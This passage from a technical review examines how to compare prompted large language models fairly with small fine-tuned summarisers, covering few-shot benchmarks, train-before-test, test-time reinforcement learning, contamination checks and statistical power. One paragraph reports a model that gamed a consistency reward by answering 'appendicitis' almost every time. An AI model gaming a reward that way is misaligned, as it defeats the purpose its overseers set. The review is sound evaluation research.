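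A test on reference summaries usually resembles the same-grammar case, because the training and test summaries come from one source. We might therefore expect a fine-tuned model to keep some of its lead over a prompted one, even when both use the same underlying model and the same examples. Results also varied far more between models with prompting than with fine-tuning. A low score with examples in the prompt may therefore mean that a model is poor at learning from prompts rather than poor at the task itself.

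### The same examples for different models

*BUFFET* (Asai, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to 54 languages. It combines 15 datasets and provides fixed sets of examples, so that every model can learn from the same ones. Two of its tasks require free generation: summarising XL-Sum articles, and writing a question when given a passage and the answer. Each language had eight examples for writing questions but only one for summarising, because whole articles take up so much of the prompt. The researchers averaged the results over three sets of examples.

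The table compares ChatGPT with mT5-base. BLEU, like ROUGE, measures word overlap with a reference.

| Model and preparation | Questions (BLEU) | Summaries (ROUGE-2) |
|---|---|---|
| mT5, fine-tuned on the few examples | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| mT5, fine-tuned on English data | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| mT5, fine-tuned on English data, then the few examples | 12.5 | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT, few examples in the prompt, English instruction | 21.2 | 5.4 |
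| ChatGPT, few examples in the prompt, translated instruction | 21.1 | 11.4 |

When both models had only the few examples, ChatGPT did better on both tasks. mT5 did better on summaries only after training on a full English dataset for the same task. The abstract of *BUFFET* emphasises that ChatGPT often does worse than the much smaller mT5, but this refers to the mT5 trained on English data. *BUFFET* also acknowledges that prompting a large model can work better when no such data exists. Ghosh and colleagues list *BUFFET* among the studies whose setups were biased towards fine-tuning.

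ChatGPT scored low on summarisation with an English instruction largely because it often wrote a sensible summary in English instead of the language of the article. Translating the instruction more than doubled its score and reduced mT5's lead from 6.4 points to 0.4. Asai and colleagues deliberately kept the prompts fixed, but the best prompt for one model may work badly for another.

mT5 seems to have had the same problem. Trained on English data alone, it scored 6.2 on summaries, and one example in the target language raised that to 11.8. The example probably just stopped mT5 from writing in English, a habit that mBART-50 also picked up from English training in Parnell and colleagues' study.

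Giving models the same examples can hurt one of them. mT0, a 13-billion-parameter version of mT5 with instruction tuning that included XL-Sum, scored 12.0 on summaries from an English instruction alone and 3.4 when the prompt also had an example. Asai and colleagues suspect that training on instructions without worked examples left the model poor at using examples. The best set of examples also differed between two related models, BLOOM and BLOOMZ, in about half of the cases.

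### Two examples against a training set

Park and colleagues also put examples in the prompt, but they compared the prompted models with an mT5-base fine-tuned on far more examples. The table shows ROUGE-1 for summaries written in English, which avoid the tokeniser problems that make scores in other languages doubtful. The scores are averaged over articles in Thai, Gujarati, Marathi, Burmese and Sinhala. The fine-tuned mT5 averaged 27.3 on the same languages.

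| Model | No examples | One example | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4 | 12.6 | 15.0 | 15.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 7.5 | 8.5 | 8.2 |

Giving GPT-4 two examples closed about a fifth of the gap between it and mT5. Park and colleagues describe the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as competitive, but both models' scores were still less than 60% of mT5's.

The comparison is unequal in several ways that probably favour mT5. CrossSum has up to about a thousand article-summary pairs for each of these languages, while the prompted models saw two at most. To save computing, Park and colleagues also chose the shortest examples they could find, so the models learned from unusual articles. The instruction asked for a summary in English but didn't give a length. If GPT-4's summaries were as overlong as ChatGPT's in Wang and colleagues' test, two brief examples may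 not have shortened them enough.

More examples might help, and newer models can fit more in a prompt. *A Survey on Transformer Context Extension* (2025) credits Agarwal and colleagues (2024) with proposing many-shot learning, which places hundreds or thousands of examples in a long prompt. If each article and its summary took 500 tokens, the 4,000 pairs in the Eastmere archive would take two million tokens. A 100,000-token prompt would hold 200 pairs, while OPT's 2,048-token limit would allow only four.

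Many-shot prompting gives a large model a set of examples much closer to a small model's fine-tuning set. Ghosh and colleagues cite work in which prompting with very many examples outperformed fine-tuning. Prompting might also avoid some of the damage that fine-tuning does, since they note that a prompted model keeps general language understanding that a fine-tuned one partly forgets. A fair test for summarisation would give a large model 200 pairs in its prompt and fine-tune the small model on the same 200.

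### Training every model before the test

Two models given the same prompt and examples may still not be equally prepared, because their developers may have trained them on very different amounts of similar material. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It includes adding question-and-answer data to pretraining, or choosing pretraining text by how well it improves benchmark scores. Unlike training on leaked test items, it breaks no rule. They compare it to altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. The organisers did not ban it, and other athletes took it up.

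Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose the same solution for language models, which is to train all of them on the task. They tried it on 56 base models, meaning models without instruction tuning, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. To compare newer models with older ones, they fitted the equation

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is a model's accuracy and C is the compute used to pretrain it. Below a threshold c, models do no better than guessing, with accuracy r, and above it accuracy rises at a rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

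Before any extra training, θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For MMLU, the researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests. For GSM8K, they fine-tuned the models on about 600,000 maths problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and θ became small and not statistically significant. Individual models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved by 21.

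The result held when the researchers varied the training settings, which suggests that it did not arise because the original settings happened to suit older models. They also tested the method on a difference they had created by training copies of the older models on the task. The copies beat the originals by slightly more than the newer models had, but this difference also disappeared after they trained both groups further.

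On MMLU, much of the newer models' lead depended on the answer format. The standard test lists four options and asks the model to pick one. When each model was instead scored on which answer it gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question, newer models no longer led. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily have more knowledge. In summarisation, the equivalent would be a model that learned to begin summaries with "EASTMERE:" but was no better at choosing the important facts.

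### 61 models and 24 benchmarks

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested the method on a much larger scale. They used 61 models from six families, each with up to 14 billion parameters, and included instruction-tuned versions. For each of 24 benchmarks, they followed these steps:

1. Take up to 50,000 training examples from the benchmark and keep separate examples for validation and testing.
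2. Fine-tune every model for five passes through the training examples, once at each of three learning rates. The learning rate controls how much each update changes the weights.
3. For each model, keep the version that does best on the validation examples.
4. Test that version without examples in the prompt, and rank the 61 models by score.

The researchers used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. They also ranked the models as released, to see how much the training changed the rankings.

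To measure how well two benchmarks agree on the ranking, they used Kendall's tau. If two benchmarks put S pairs of models in the same order and O pairs in opposite orders, then, ignoring ties,

τ = (S − O) / (S + O)

The 61 models form 1,830 pairs. For the models as released, the average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, which corresponds to about 440 pairs of models ranked in opposite orders. After the models received the same training, the average τ was 0.76, or about 220 such pairs, so equal training roughly halved the disagreements. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

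Placing five examples in the prompt, with no training, raised the average to 0.61. This improvement was less than half of that from fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues regard examples in the prompt as weaker preparation than fine-tuning.

The models' very different sizes account for some of this agreement. When the researchers compared only models of similar size, the averages were much lower:

| Parameters | As released | After the same training |
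|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All sizes | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Giving the models the same training made rankings more consistent across benchmarks in every group, but the rankings of 7-billion-parameter models still differed a lot from one benchmark to another. Comparisons between large and small models were much more consistent. After the training, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and models pretrained with more compute generally scored higher on that factor.

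Some choices by the researchers may have made the method look better than it is. They left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with training. When a model failed to improve on one of the remaining benchmarks, they used its score from before training. However, they also left out a benchmark that ranked the released models in the opposite order from nearly all the others, and including it would have lowered the average for released models.

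### How far the result applies to summaries

Models have to generate their answers on only two of the 24 benchmarks. On GSM8K they solve maths problems, and on NQ-Open they give short factual answers. The other 22 benchmarks are scored by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers. The training made the rankings on GSM8K and NQ-Open much more like those on the other benchmarks. NQ-Open's average τ with the others rose from 0.23 to 0.74, and GSM8K's rose from 0.51 to 0.70. Zhang and colleagues left out seven more generation benchmarks because they took too much computing and were too hard for the smallest models.

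None of the 24 tasks is summarisation, and the six model families don't include sequence-to-sequence models such as mT5. These models may learn more from a few hundred article-summary pairs than a decoder-only model of the same size.

Still, if larger models usually do better after the same training on tasks as different as maths and grammar, as these results suggest, a general-purpose model trained on the Eastmere archive's 4,000 pairs would probably overtake the small one. Both would learn the house style, but the larger model could draw on more general knowledge and reading ability.

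Even after equal training, the model with the higher ROUGE score may not be the better summariser. If the reference summaries contain facts missing from the articles, as in XSum, both models may learn to guess such facts, and the one with more general knowledge may score higher because it guesses better. People would still have to check the summaries against the articles.

None of these experiments fine-tuned a general-purpose model and a small model on the same article-summary pairs, which would directly test whether the general-purpose model lacks a capability that the small one has. *BUFFET* comes closest to equal conditions for summarization, but it put its one example in ChatGPT's prompt and used the same example to update mT5's weights.

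### Reinforcement learning on the test questions

The choice of training set can change the result of supervised fine-tuning. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 maths problems, varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the source. An evaluator who picked one of those sets could easily have overestimated or underestimated the model's ability.

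Wang and Heckel propose a version of train-before-test that needs only one question with a known answer. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The first stage trains the model on that single question, rewarding correct answers, which mainly teaches it the format. The second stage trains it on the test questions themselves, without the answers. The model generates 32 responses to each question, and the program rewards those that give the most common answer. If 18 of the 32 responses end in "12", those 18 get the reward, even if the right answer is 14.

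The comparison is fair even though the models train on the test questions, because the training doesn't use the correct answers and is the same for every model. Wang and Heckel also trained on half of MATH500 and tested on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly identical, so the models had not just adapted to particular questions.

They then used the method to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for maths, with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. In published results, the fine-tuned versions scored an average of 27 percentage points higher than the base model. After all the models were given the same reinforcement learning, the gap almost vanished, and the base model did better than several of the fine-tuned versions. Wang and Heckel concluded that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task.

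Different test conditions may account for part of the 27 points. Wang and Heckel took the earlier scores from other papers but ran the later tests themselves, so prompts and limits on answer length may have changed too. On MATH500, the base version of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, while a fine-tuned version fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. Extra practice should not make a model worse at the task, so the drop suggests that the two sets of scores came from somewhat different conditions. Even so, this difference can hardly account for most of the base version's improvement.

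DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which learned from the worked solutions of a much stronger model, stayed ahead after the reinforcement learning, although other advantages disappeared. This makes the other results more convincing, because it shows that the method does not make all models look the same.

The approach also worked outside maths. On a test of diagnosing patients from their records, Gemma-3-1B, a small general-purpose model, scored 21.9% before the reinforcement learning, worse than random guessing, and 42.3% after it. Two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, were about as accurate as human doctors. The first stage was essential here. When Wang and Heckel skipped it for another small model, the model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because it could earn the reward just by giving answers that agreed with one another.

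That reward is hard to use for summaries. Thirty-two maths solutions may share a final answer, but 32 summaries of the swimming pool article would probably all be worded differently, so none would have a majority. Wang and Heckel mention the same problem for computer code. Rewarding summaries that resemble the others might teach the model to write the blandest possible summary, much as the small medical model learned to diagnose appendicitis.

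### Objections and replies

Many companies make it hard or impossible for outsiders to fine-tune their models, including some of the best general-purpose ones. Zhang and colleagues respond that the companies are at fault, and hope that this kind of testing will encourage more openness. That may be a reasonable long-term aim, but it doesn't help someone who wants to compare a closed model with mT5 today. The closest substitute for such models is many-shot prompting, which is weaker preparation than fine-tuning.

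The extra computing time is another problem. In one test by Wang and Heckel, supervised fine-tuning and testing took 32 times as long as testing the model as released, while their own method took 6.6 times as long. Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluators could save time by using fewer benchmarks, since rankings agree more closely across benchmarks after training. This doesn't help much with a single summarisation task, but time is a weaker objection there, because fine-tuning one large model on 4,000 pairs is much faster than fine-tuning 61 models on 24 benchmarks.

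Some people use models as released, so a ranking made after training may be irrelevant to them. Supporters of train-before-test accept this. Zhang explains in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* that ordinary rankings show which model works best immediately, while rankings after training show which adapts best to new data. A company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own archive might choose badly if it relies on a ranking of released models.

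The most serious objection is that training may teach a skill instead of revealing one. A model fine-tuned on 600,000 maths problems may have learned a good deal of maths from them. In reply, Zhang and colleagues point to a ranking of the base models by how well they predicted recent, ordinary text from Wikipedia and two other sources. This ranking agreed closely with the models' benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. The final rankings therefore seem to depend largely on differences that existed before fine-tuning.

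For instruction-tuned models, the same comparison gave an average τ of only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to instruction tuning, which tends to make models worse at predicting ordinary text but better at benchmarks. That is plausible, but their reply is still much weaker for chat models, which most summarisation studies compare with small fine-tuned ones. A difference that exists before training might also be a difference in how quickly models learn, since two models can both lack a skill while one is much better prepared to acquire it.

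Wang and Heckel have a stronger reply to this objection, because their method gives the model very little new information. One solved problem cannot teach a model most of the maths in MATH500, and the second stage rewards only the answer the model already gives most often. If accuracy rises from below 1% to 40%, the model probably had most of the necessary ability from the start. For summarisation, closing the gap with only about fifty training pairs would be similar evidence of existing ability.

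A score from a prompt alone is a lower bound on what a model can do at its best, since the best score over all prompts and amounts of training can't be lower and may be much higher. An evaluator therefore can't rule out a dangerous ability because one prompt failed, as a better prompt or a few hours of training might succeed. Wang and Heckel likewise warn that direct testing can systematically underestimate models, and Gemma-3-1B's first score in the diagnosis test is an example. The same caution applies to the claim that ChatGPT lacks the capability to summarise across languages, which Parnell and colleagues based on one prompt. The bound holds only if the score reflects the ability in question, and a model that has memorised the test answers can score well without that ability.

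## Checks for task data the models had already seen

A model may score well on a summarisation test because its training data included the test or a lot of similar material. The label "zero-shot" doesn't rule this out, because it describes only what the experimenter did, and the experimenter usually doesn't know what the developer trained the model on. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, use a stricter definition, under which a test is zero-shot only if the model has never seen an example of the task. Outsiders can rarely confirm this for a commercial chat model and a well-known dataset.

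### Three kinds of exposure

Suppose that the Eastmere archive has been online for years and a developer's crawler copied parts of it. What the crawler collected matters a good deal:

- **Test articles with their reference summaries.** The model may recall the references instead of summarising. Its score would then be too high even as a forecast for next week's articles in the same newspaper.
- **Test articles alone.** The model gets to know the names and topics, but sees nothing of how the newspaper summarises them.
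- **Other articles with their summaries.** The model learns the house style, which is also what the small model gets from fine-tuning. Its score may be a good forecast for this newspaper, but it overstates what the model could do from an instruction alone for a newspaper it has never seen.

Li and Flanigan call the last kind "task contamination". Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, call it "prior task understanding" and use "contamination" only for leaks that give information about the answers to test items.

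Test items drawn from news could easily leak into training data. Any full copy of a BBC page used in XSum contains both the article and its reference summary. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) notes that people also upload finished datasets to sites such as GitHub. It reports a search of C4, a large public collection of web text, for reference texts from several test sets, including XSum's. The matching text was a tiny fraction of the corpus, but a model trained on it could simply retrieve the right answers.

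### How much each kind raises a score

Palavalli and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, to measure the effect on summaries. They divided each dataset into three equal parts and fine-tuned every copy of the model on the first. Before fine-tuning, they trained some copies on the second part and others on the third, which was the test set with its references. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores.

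| Training | CNN/DailyMail | SAMSum (chats) | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, instruction only | 22.0 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 27.2 | 33.0 | 26.3 |
| Reading other examples, then fine-tuning | 29.8 | 33.6 | 26.4 |
| Reading the test items, then fine-tuning | 29.8 | 34.3 | 26.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the test items themselves | 33.6 | 36.4 | 29.9 |

Training the model once on the test items and their answers raised its score by at most 0.7 points more than training it on other examples. Ordinary fine-tuning helped the model far more, adding 5 to 21 points to its instruction-only score. The result might not hold for a current chat model, because larger models memorise more and a popular test set may occur many times in a web crawl.

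The order of the text mattered too. When the XSum test summaries came before their articles, as they do on a BBC page, the model scored 26.3, no better than without any exposure.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, left out the fine-tuning, which might have hidden some of the effect of contamination. They pretrained small GPT-2 models from scratch and tested them on summarising CNN/DailyMail articles. ROUGE-1 was 24.8 for the clean model, 26.8 for one whose pretraining data included the test articles, and 28.8 for one whose data also included the prompt and reference summaries. The clean model's score varied by well over a point between runs, so the gain from the articles alone is uncertain. Because no model was trained on other CNN/DailyMail examples, the full four-point gain may come partly from learning to write a summary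 after the prompt.

Repeating the test data up to 20 times kept raising ROUGE scores, while scores on a neural metric that grades qualities such as coherence and relevance rose at first and then fell. ROUGE is therefore particularly easy to inflate with memorised wording.

*Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (Dubey, 2024) tested whether training on test texts without their answers raises accuracy, using 25 classification tasks. The study trained one copy of BERT or GPT-2 on unlabelled texts from the test set and another on the same number of unlabelled texts from elsewhere in the dataset, then trained both on 50 or 100 labelled examples. Training on the non-test texts raised average accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, and using the test texts instead changed the averages by less than half a point in either direction. A test of Mistral 7B with prompts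 gave the same result.

Dubey repeated each comparison 20 to 100 times with new random samples. The repetition was necessary because a single sample per task had a roughly even chance of showing a "significant" bias that wasn't there. The experiment covers only classification, and it doesn't show that the exposure is harmless. If only one of the two models being compared was trained on the dataset's texts, it may gain those few points on the benchmark without being any better elsewhere.

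### Exposure among general-purpose models

Some general-purpose models were openly trained on the standard summarisation datasets. The instruction-tuning collections for T0 and Google's FLAN models both include CNN/DailyMail, XSum and SAMSum, so these models had already seen XSum's training examples before any "zero-shot" test on XSum. The same is true of mT0 when it is tested on XL-Sum.

If a general-purpose model has already seen the task data, the gap between it and a small fine-tuned model narrows. A loss despite this exposure is therefore stronger evidence of a real deficit, while a win may not carry over to an unfamiliar collection. Train-before-test can even out the models' familiarity with the task, but it does not remove memorised references.

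Developers of closed models don't publish such lists, so Li and Flanigan looked for indirect evidence. They ran 12 models, including five versions of GPT-3, on 16 classification datasets and compared each result with the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common label. Of the 192 pairs of model and dataset, 136 involved a dataset released before the developer collected the model's training data, and 56 involved a later one. The models beat the baseline significantly more often on the earlier datasets. In 51 of the later pairs, the model also failed to produce examples of the task on request, and only one of these results was significantly above the baseline.

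Newer datasets might be harder. Li and Flanigan checked this with fine-tuned models, whose accuracy was unrelated to the year a dataset was released. But their pooled comparison has another weakness, which is that the later pairs contain a larger share of results from old models. Four models with training data from 2020 or earlier account for half of the later pairs and only about a quarter of the earlier ones. A comparison within each model, which avoids this problem, also favoured the earlier datasets.

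Some of Li and Flanigan's other evidence is less convincing. Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of the open model LLaMA, had eight examples of a sentiment task in its fine-tuning data and gained 14.6 percentage points on that task. But its largest gain, 24.2 points, was on a dataset for which they found no examples. Better instruction-following could account for both gains. The study also has no summarisation datasets, and its models are long out of date, so it gives reason to distrust the label "zero-shot" but doesn't show how much exposure raised ChatGPT's summarisation scores.

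### PISCES

Prior exposure to task data can favour the small model too. Parnell and colleagues included another small model, PISCES, among their baselines and called two of its scores "staggering". Wang, Meng and colleagues (2023) had built PISCES from mBART-50 in *Towards Unifying Multi-Lingual and Cross-Lingual Summarization*. They pretrained it further on 20.6 million pairs of translated sentences and 3.1 million artificial article-summary pairs, in English, French, Hindi, Chinese, Thai and Turkish. They then fine-tuned it on WikiLingua, leaving out Turkish to test how it handled an unseen language.

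Parnell and colleagues downloaded PISCES and tested it on WikiLingua without training it themselves. The table shows mROUGE for summaries of English articles.

| Summary language | PISCES | mBART-50, fully fine-tuned | In PISCES's extra pretraining | In its fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 47.13 | 26.77 | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese | 42.65 | 24.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Turkish | 4.32 | 18.56 | Yes | No |
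| Indonesian | 1.83 | 19.28 | No | No |
| Russian | 0.59 | 17.10 | No | No |
| Arabic | 0.34 | 16.95 | No | No |

Parnell and colleagues suspected that some of PISCES's training data overlapped with their test sets. They also suggested that its pretraining, which included Chinese and Thai, may instead have suited the test sets extraordinarily well.

The Turkish result is evidence against the innocent explanation. The extra pretraining used 3.4 million English-Turkish sentence pairs, more than for Chinese (1.3 million) or Thai (2.3 million), and also included artificial Turkish summaries. Turkish differs from Chinese and Thai in the fine-tuning stage. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, the fine-tuned PISCES averaged only 3.1 for Turkish summaries of English articles, close to the 4.32 here. The download was therefore probably the fine-tuned version, although its Hugging Face page describes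 the model as "pre-trained" and doesn't mention fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning alone can't explain PISCES's high scores in Parnell and colleagues' test, though. On test articles that Wang and colleagues had held out, the fine-tuned model averaged about 14 points lower in Chinese (28.8) and 15 points lower in Thai (31.9).

The most likely cause is that the two teams split WikiLingua differently. Wang and colleagues made their own split so that versions of one article in different languages would not appear in both the training and test sets. Parnell and colleagues used the original release. Many of the test articles Parnell and colleagues used may therefore have been in PISCES's training set, even though each split is sound by itself.

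A rough calculation shows that this could account for the scores. Wang and colleagues' training set has about 71% of their English-Chinese pairs and 62% of their English-Thai pairs. Suppose that Parnell and colleagues' test articles fell into it in the same proportions, and that PISCES did as well on the rest as it had in Wang and colleagues' tests. Its average score on the articles it had trained on would then be

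Chinese: (42.65 − 0.29 × 28.8) / 0.71 ≈ 48

Thai: (47.13 − 0.38 × 31.9) / 0.62 ≈ 56

A model could plausibly get scores like these on summaries it had trained on repeatedly. Fine-tuning ran for ten epochs, and the English, French and original-language versions of an article could all have the same target summary. Anyone with both splits could settle the question by scoring the two groups of articles separately.

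The anomaly also inflates PISCES's average. PISCES averages 16.14 over the six languages, ahead of both ChatGPT and SumTra with no cross-lingual examples, but 1.77 over the four languages other than Chinese and Thai.

Such mistakes are not unusual with small models. The first split of CrossSum had a similar leak. According to its Hugging Face page, users of *fi summariser*, a Finnish summariser based on mBART-50, should ignore an earlier version's benchmark score because of leaked test data.

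### How to look for exposure

The most direct method is to search the training data for n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words, from the test set. For its PaLM model, Google counted a test item as contaminated if at least 70% of its 8-grams occurred in the training data. The test item "EASTMERE: Council shuts pool over £2m roof bill" has eight words and therefore only one 8-gram, so the search would miss a translation or a copy with "closes" instead of "shuts". Searches can also flag harmless text, because unrelated documents share stock phrases and quotations.

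Some developers compare a model's scores on "clean" and "dirty" test items. If the scores are similar, they conclude that contamination made no difference. Jiang and colleagues tried this check, using the rules from Meta's Llama 2 report, on a model trained on every CNN/DailyMail test item and its reference summary. The dirty items scored 0.698 on the neural metric and the rest scored 0.695, so a developer using this check would have concluded that contamination made no difference, even though Jiang and colleagues knew the model's scores were inflated.

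Researchers can rule out memorised test items without access to the training data by testing on articles published after the developer collected that data. Goyal and colleagues used news from 2022 to test GPT-3 for this reason. The model may still be familiar with the task, though, because new BBC articles have the same style of summary as older ones, and it may have seen thousands of those.

Dates can also mislead. Li and Flanigan found signs of contamination in GPT-3 models for FOMC, a financial dataset released after the models' training data was collected. The dataset's creators had tried it on GPT-3 before releasing it, and OpenAI may have used their inputs for training. Scores can also drop on newer items without contamination, for example because the articles' subjects or difficulty changed.

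In a completion test, the experimenter asks the model to reproduce part of the dataset. For a summarisation dataset, the prompt might give the dataset's name and the first half of a reference summary, without the article, and ask for the rest. An exact match for a long, unusual sentence is strong evidence of memorisation. A match for a short headline such as "EASTMERE: Council shuts pool" is weaker evidence, because the model might have guessed the ending.

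A failed completion is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the text, since a model can learn from text that it can't recite. Li and Flanigan's looser test, which prompts the model for any examples of the task, missed the sentiment examples that they had found in Alpaca's data. The test can also give false positives, because a capable model can invent a plausible example from a description of the task.

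Statistical tests check for subtler traces. One tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a dataset in its published order than in a shuffled order. Dubey ran it on a model that had seen the texts of a news-classification test set but not the labels. The test signalled contamination (p = 0.015), but accuracy on that task was not detectably inflated, so a positive result doesn't establish that a score is too high.

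### What developers publish

Developers could answer many of these questions, but few do. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined 30 language models in *Position* and found public information about the overlap between training and test data for only nine. Four had openly licensed training data that anyone could search, and the developers of the other five had published their methods and statistics for measuring overlap. The researchers obtained information about three more models by contacting developers, but found none for the remaining 18.

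They argue that developers who report a score on a public test set should also publish the training data, its overlap with the test set, or both. How informative an overlap figure is depends on how the developer defines a match. Jiang and colleagues found PaLM's rule so strict that it would remove very few documents from their own training data. A developer who used that rule could therefore report almost no overlap even if the model had been trained on paraphrases of the test set.

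## Designing a comparison: conditions, sample size and repeated runs

An evaluator can plan a fair comparison even without such disclosures. Suppose a Macedonian news agency has 1,000 articles with summaries by its editors and wants to know whether to fine-tune a small model on them or use a general-purpose one. For the test, it keeps 500 articles with summaries, all newer than either model's training data.

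### Two models, five conditions

The small model in this example is mT5-base. The general-purpose model must have open weights so that the agency can fine-tune it. The agency scores all outputs with the same code, uses an encoder unrelated to either model, and corrects any LLM judge's scores using human grades. The scores below are invented.

| Condition | General-purpose model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
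| Instruction only | 14 | – |
| Instruction with length and style | 19 | – |
| The same, with 50 examples in the prompt | 21 | – |
| Fine-tuned on those 50 examples | 23 | 12 |
| Fine-tuned on all 1,000 pairs | 27 | 24 |

Three cells are empty because mT5 has no instruction tuning and so can't follow a written request. If the agency uses a small model that can, such as FLAN-T5, it should fill in those cells.

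Different pairs of cells answer different questions:

| General-purpose model | Small model | What the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 examples in the prompt (21) | All pairs (24) | A buyer's question, if the buyer can't fine-tune the large model |
| 50 examples in the prompt (21) | 50 examples (12) | A buyer's question, if only 50 pairs exist |
| 50 examples (23) | 50 examples (12) | Capability, with little chance to learn the task from the pairs |
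| All pairs (27) | All pairs (24) | Capability after equal training, and a buyer's question if the buyer can train either model |
| Instruction only (14) | All pairs (24) | Neither |

The last comparison is close to the one behind Parnell and colleagues' claim. Few buyers would pay for 1,000 training pairs for the small model but refuse to add a line about length to the general model's prompt. The gap also doesn't isolate capability, because only the small model has been given examples of the references' style. The comparison is still useful to someone studying what members of the public get when they type "summarise this".

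### How many documents

A gap measured on 500 articles would come out differently on another 500. The paired bootstrap estimates by how much:

1. For each test article, subtract one model's score from the other's.
2. Draw 500 of these differences at random, with replacement, so that some articles appear twice and others not at all. Average them.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as the ends of a 95% interval.

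*Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) uses this recipe with 1,000 draws, and averages each system's results over several training seeds. For a simple average, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers the bootstrap unnecessary, because a formula gives nearly the same answer:

95% interval = average difference ± 1.96 × s / √n

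Here s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of articles. If s is 10 points, the interval is about ±2.8 points for 50 articles and ±0.9 for 500.

Pairing matters because some articles are hard for both models. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, the differences also have a standard deviation of 10. An analyst who ignored the pairing would calculate the standard deviation of the differences as √(10² + 10²), or 14.1, and get a margin of error of ±3.9 points for 50 articles.

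These intervals become unreliable in very small samples, especially for yes-or-no measures such as whether a summary is faithful. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports tests in which bootstrap intervals for yes-or-no data contained the true value only 63% of the time with 15 items and 89% with 100. For ratings on a scale, the figures were 91% and 95%.

Articles about the same event are not independent, nor are translations of the same article. Miller recommends treating each group of related articles as one unit, and found that doing so tripled the standard error on one reading test. In the bootstrap, the agency would draw whole groups instead of single articles.

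An evaluator can also work backwards from the smallest gap worth finding. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real gap of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With one output per article, Miller's formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

where δ is the gap. With s at 10, a gap of 4 points needs about 50 articles, 2 points needs about 200 and 1 point needs about 785. The median CrossSum test set, with 33 summaries, could reliably detect only gaps of about 4.9 points. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that a test set too small for a given gap doesn't show that the two models are equal.

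*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) points out that small tests also exaggerate the gaps they find. If the true gap is 1 point and the confidence interval is ±2.8 points, an estimate in the right direction is significant only if it is above 2.8, which is more than 2.8 times the true gap. The paper estimates that a typical translation test of 2,000 sentences has about a 75% chance of detecting a difference of 1 BLEU point.

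Human rating experiments are often even less able to detect real differences between models. Card and colleagues found that 69% of the rating experiments in their sample from a 2019 conference used 100 items or fewer, most often with three raters per item. In their simulations, that design could miss a gap of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when raters were fairly consistent. This gap equals 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which is about GPT-3's lead over BRIO on CNN/DailyMail in a study of the same design. A repeat of that study could easily fail to find the lead.

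Confidence intervals for summarisation metrics can describe how well a metric correlates with human ratings, rather than a model's score. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) calculated such intervals in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* and found them wide. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) narrowed them by running the metric on the whole test set instead of only the summaries that people had rated.

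Deutsch and colleagues also tested how the choice of what to resample affects 95% intervals for correlations across systems. When they resampled only documents, the intervals contained the correlation for new systems and documents just 58% to 70% of the time. When they resampled systems too, the figure was 82% to 98%. The news agency's bootstrap resamples only articles, so its interval applies to the two models tested and does not support a claim about general-purpose models as a group.

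### Variation between runs

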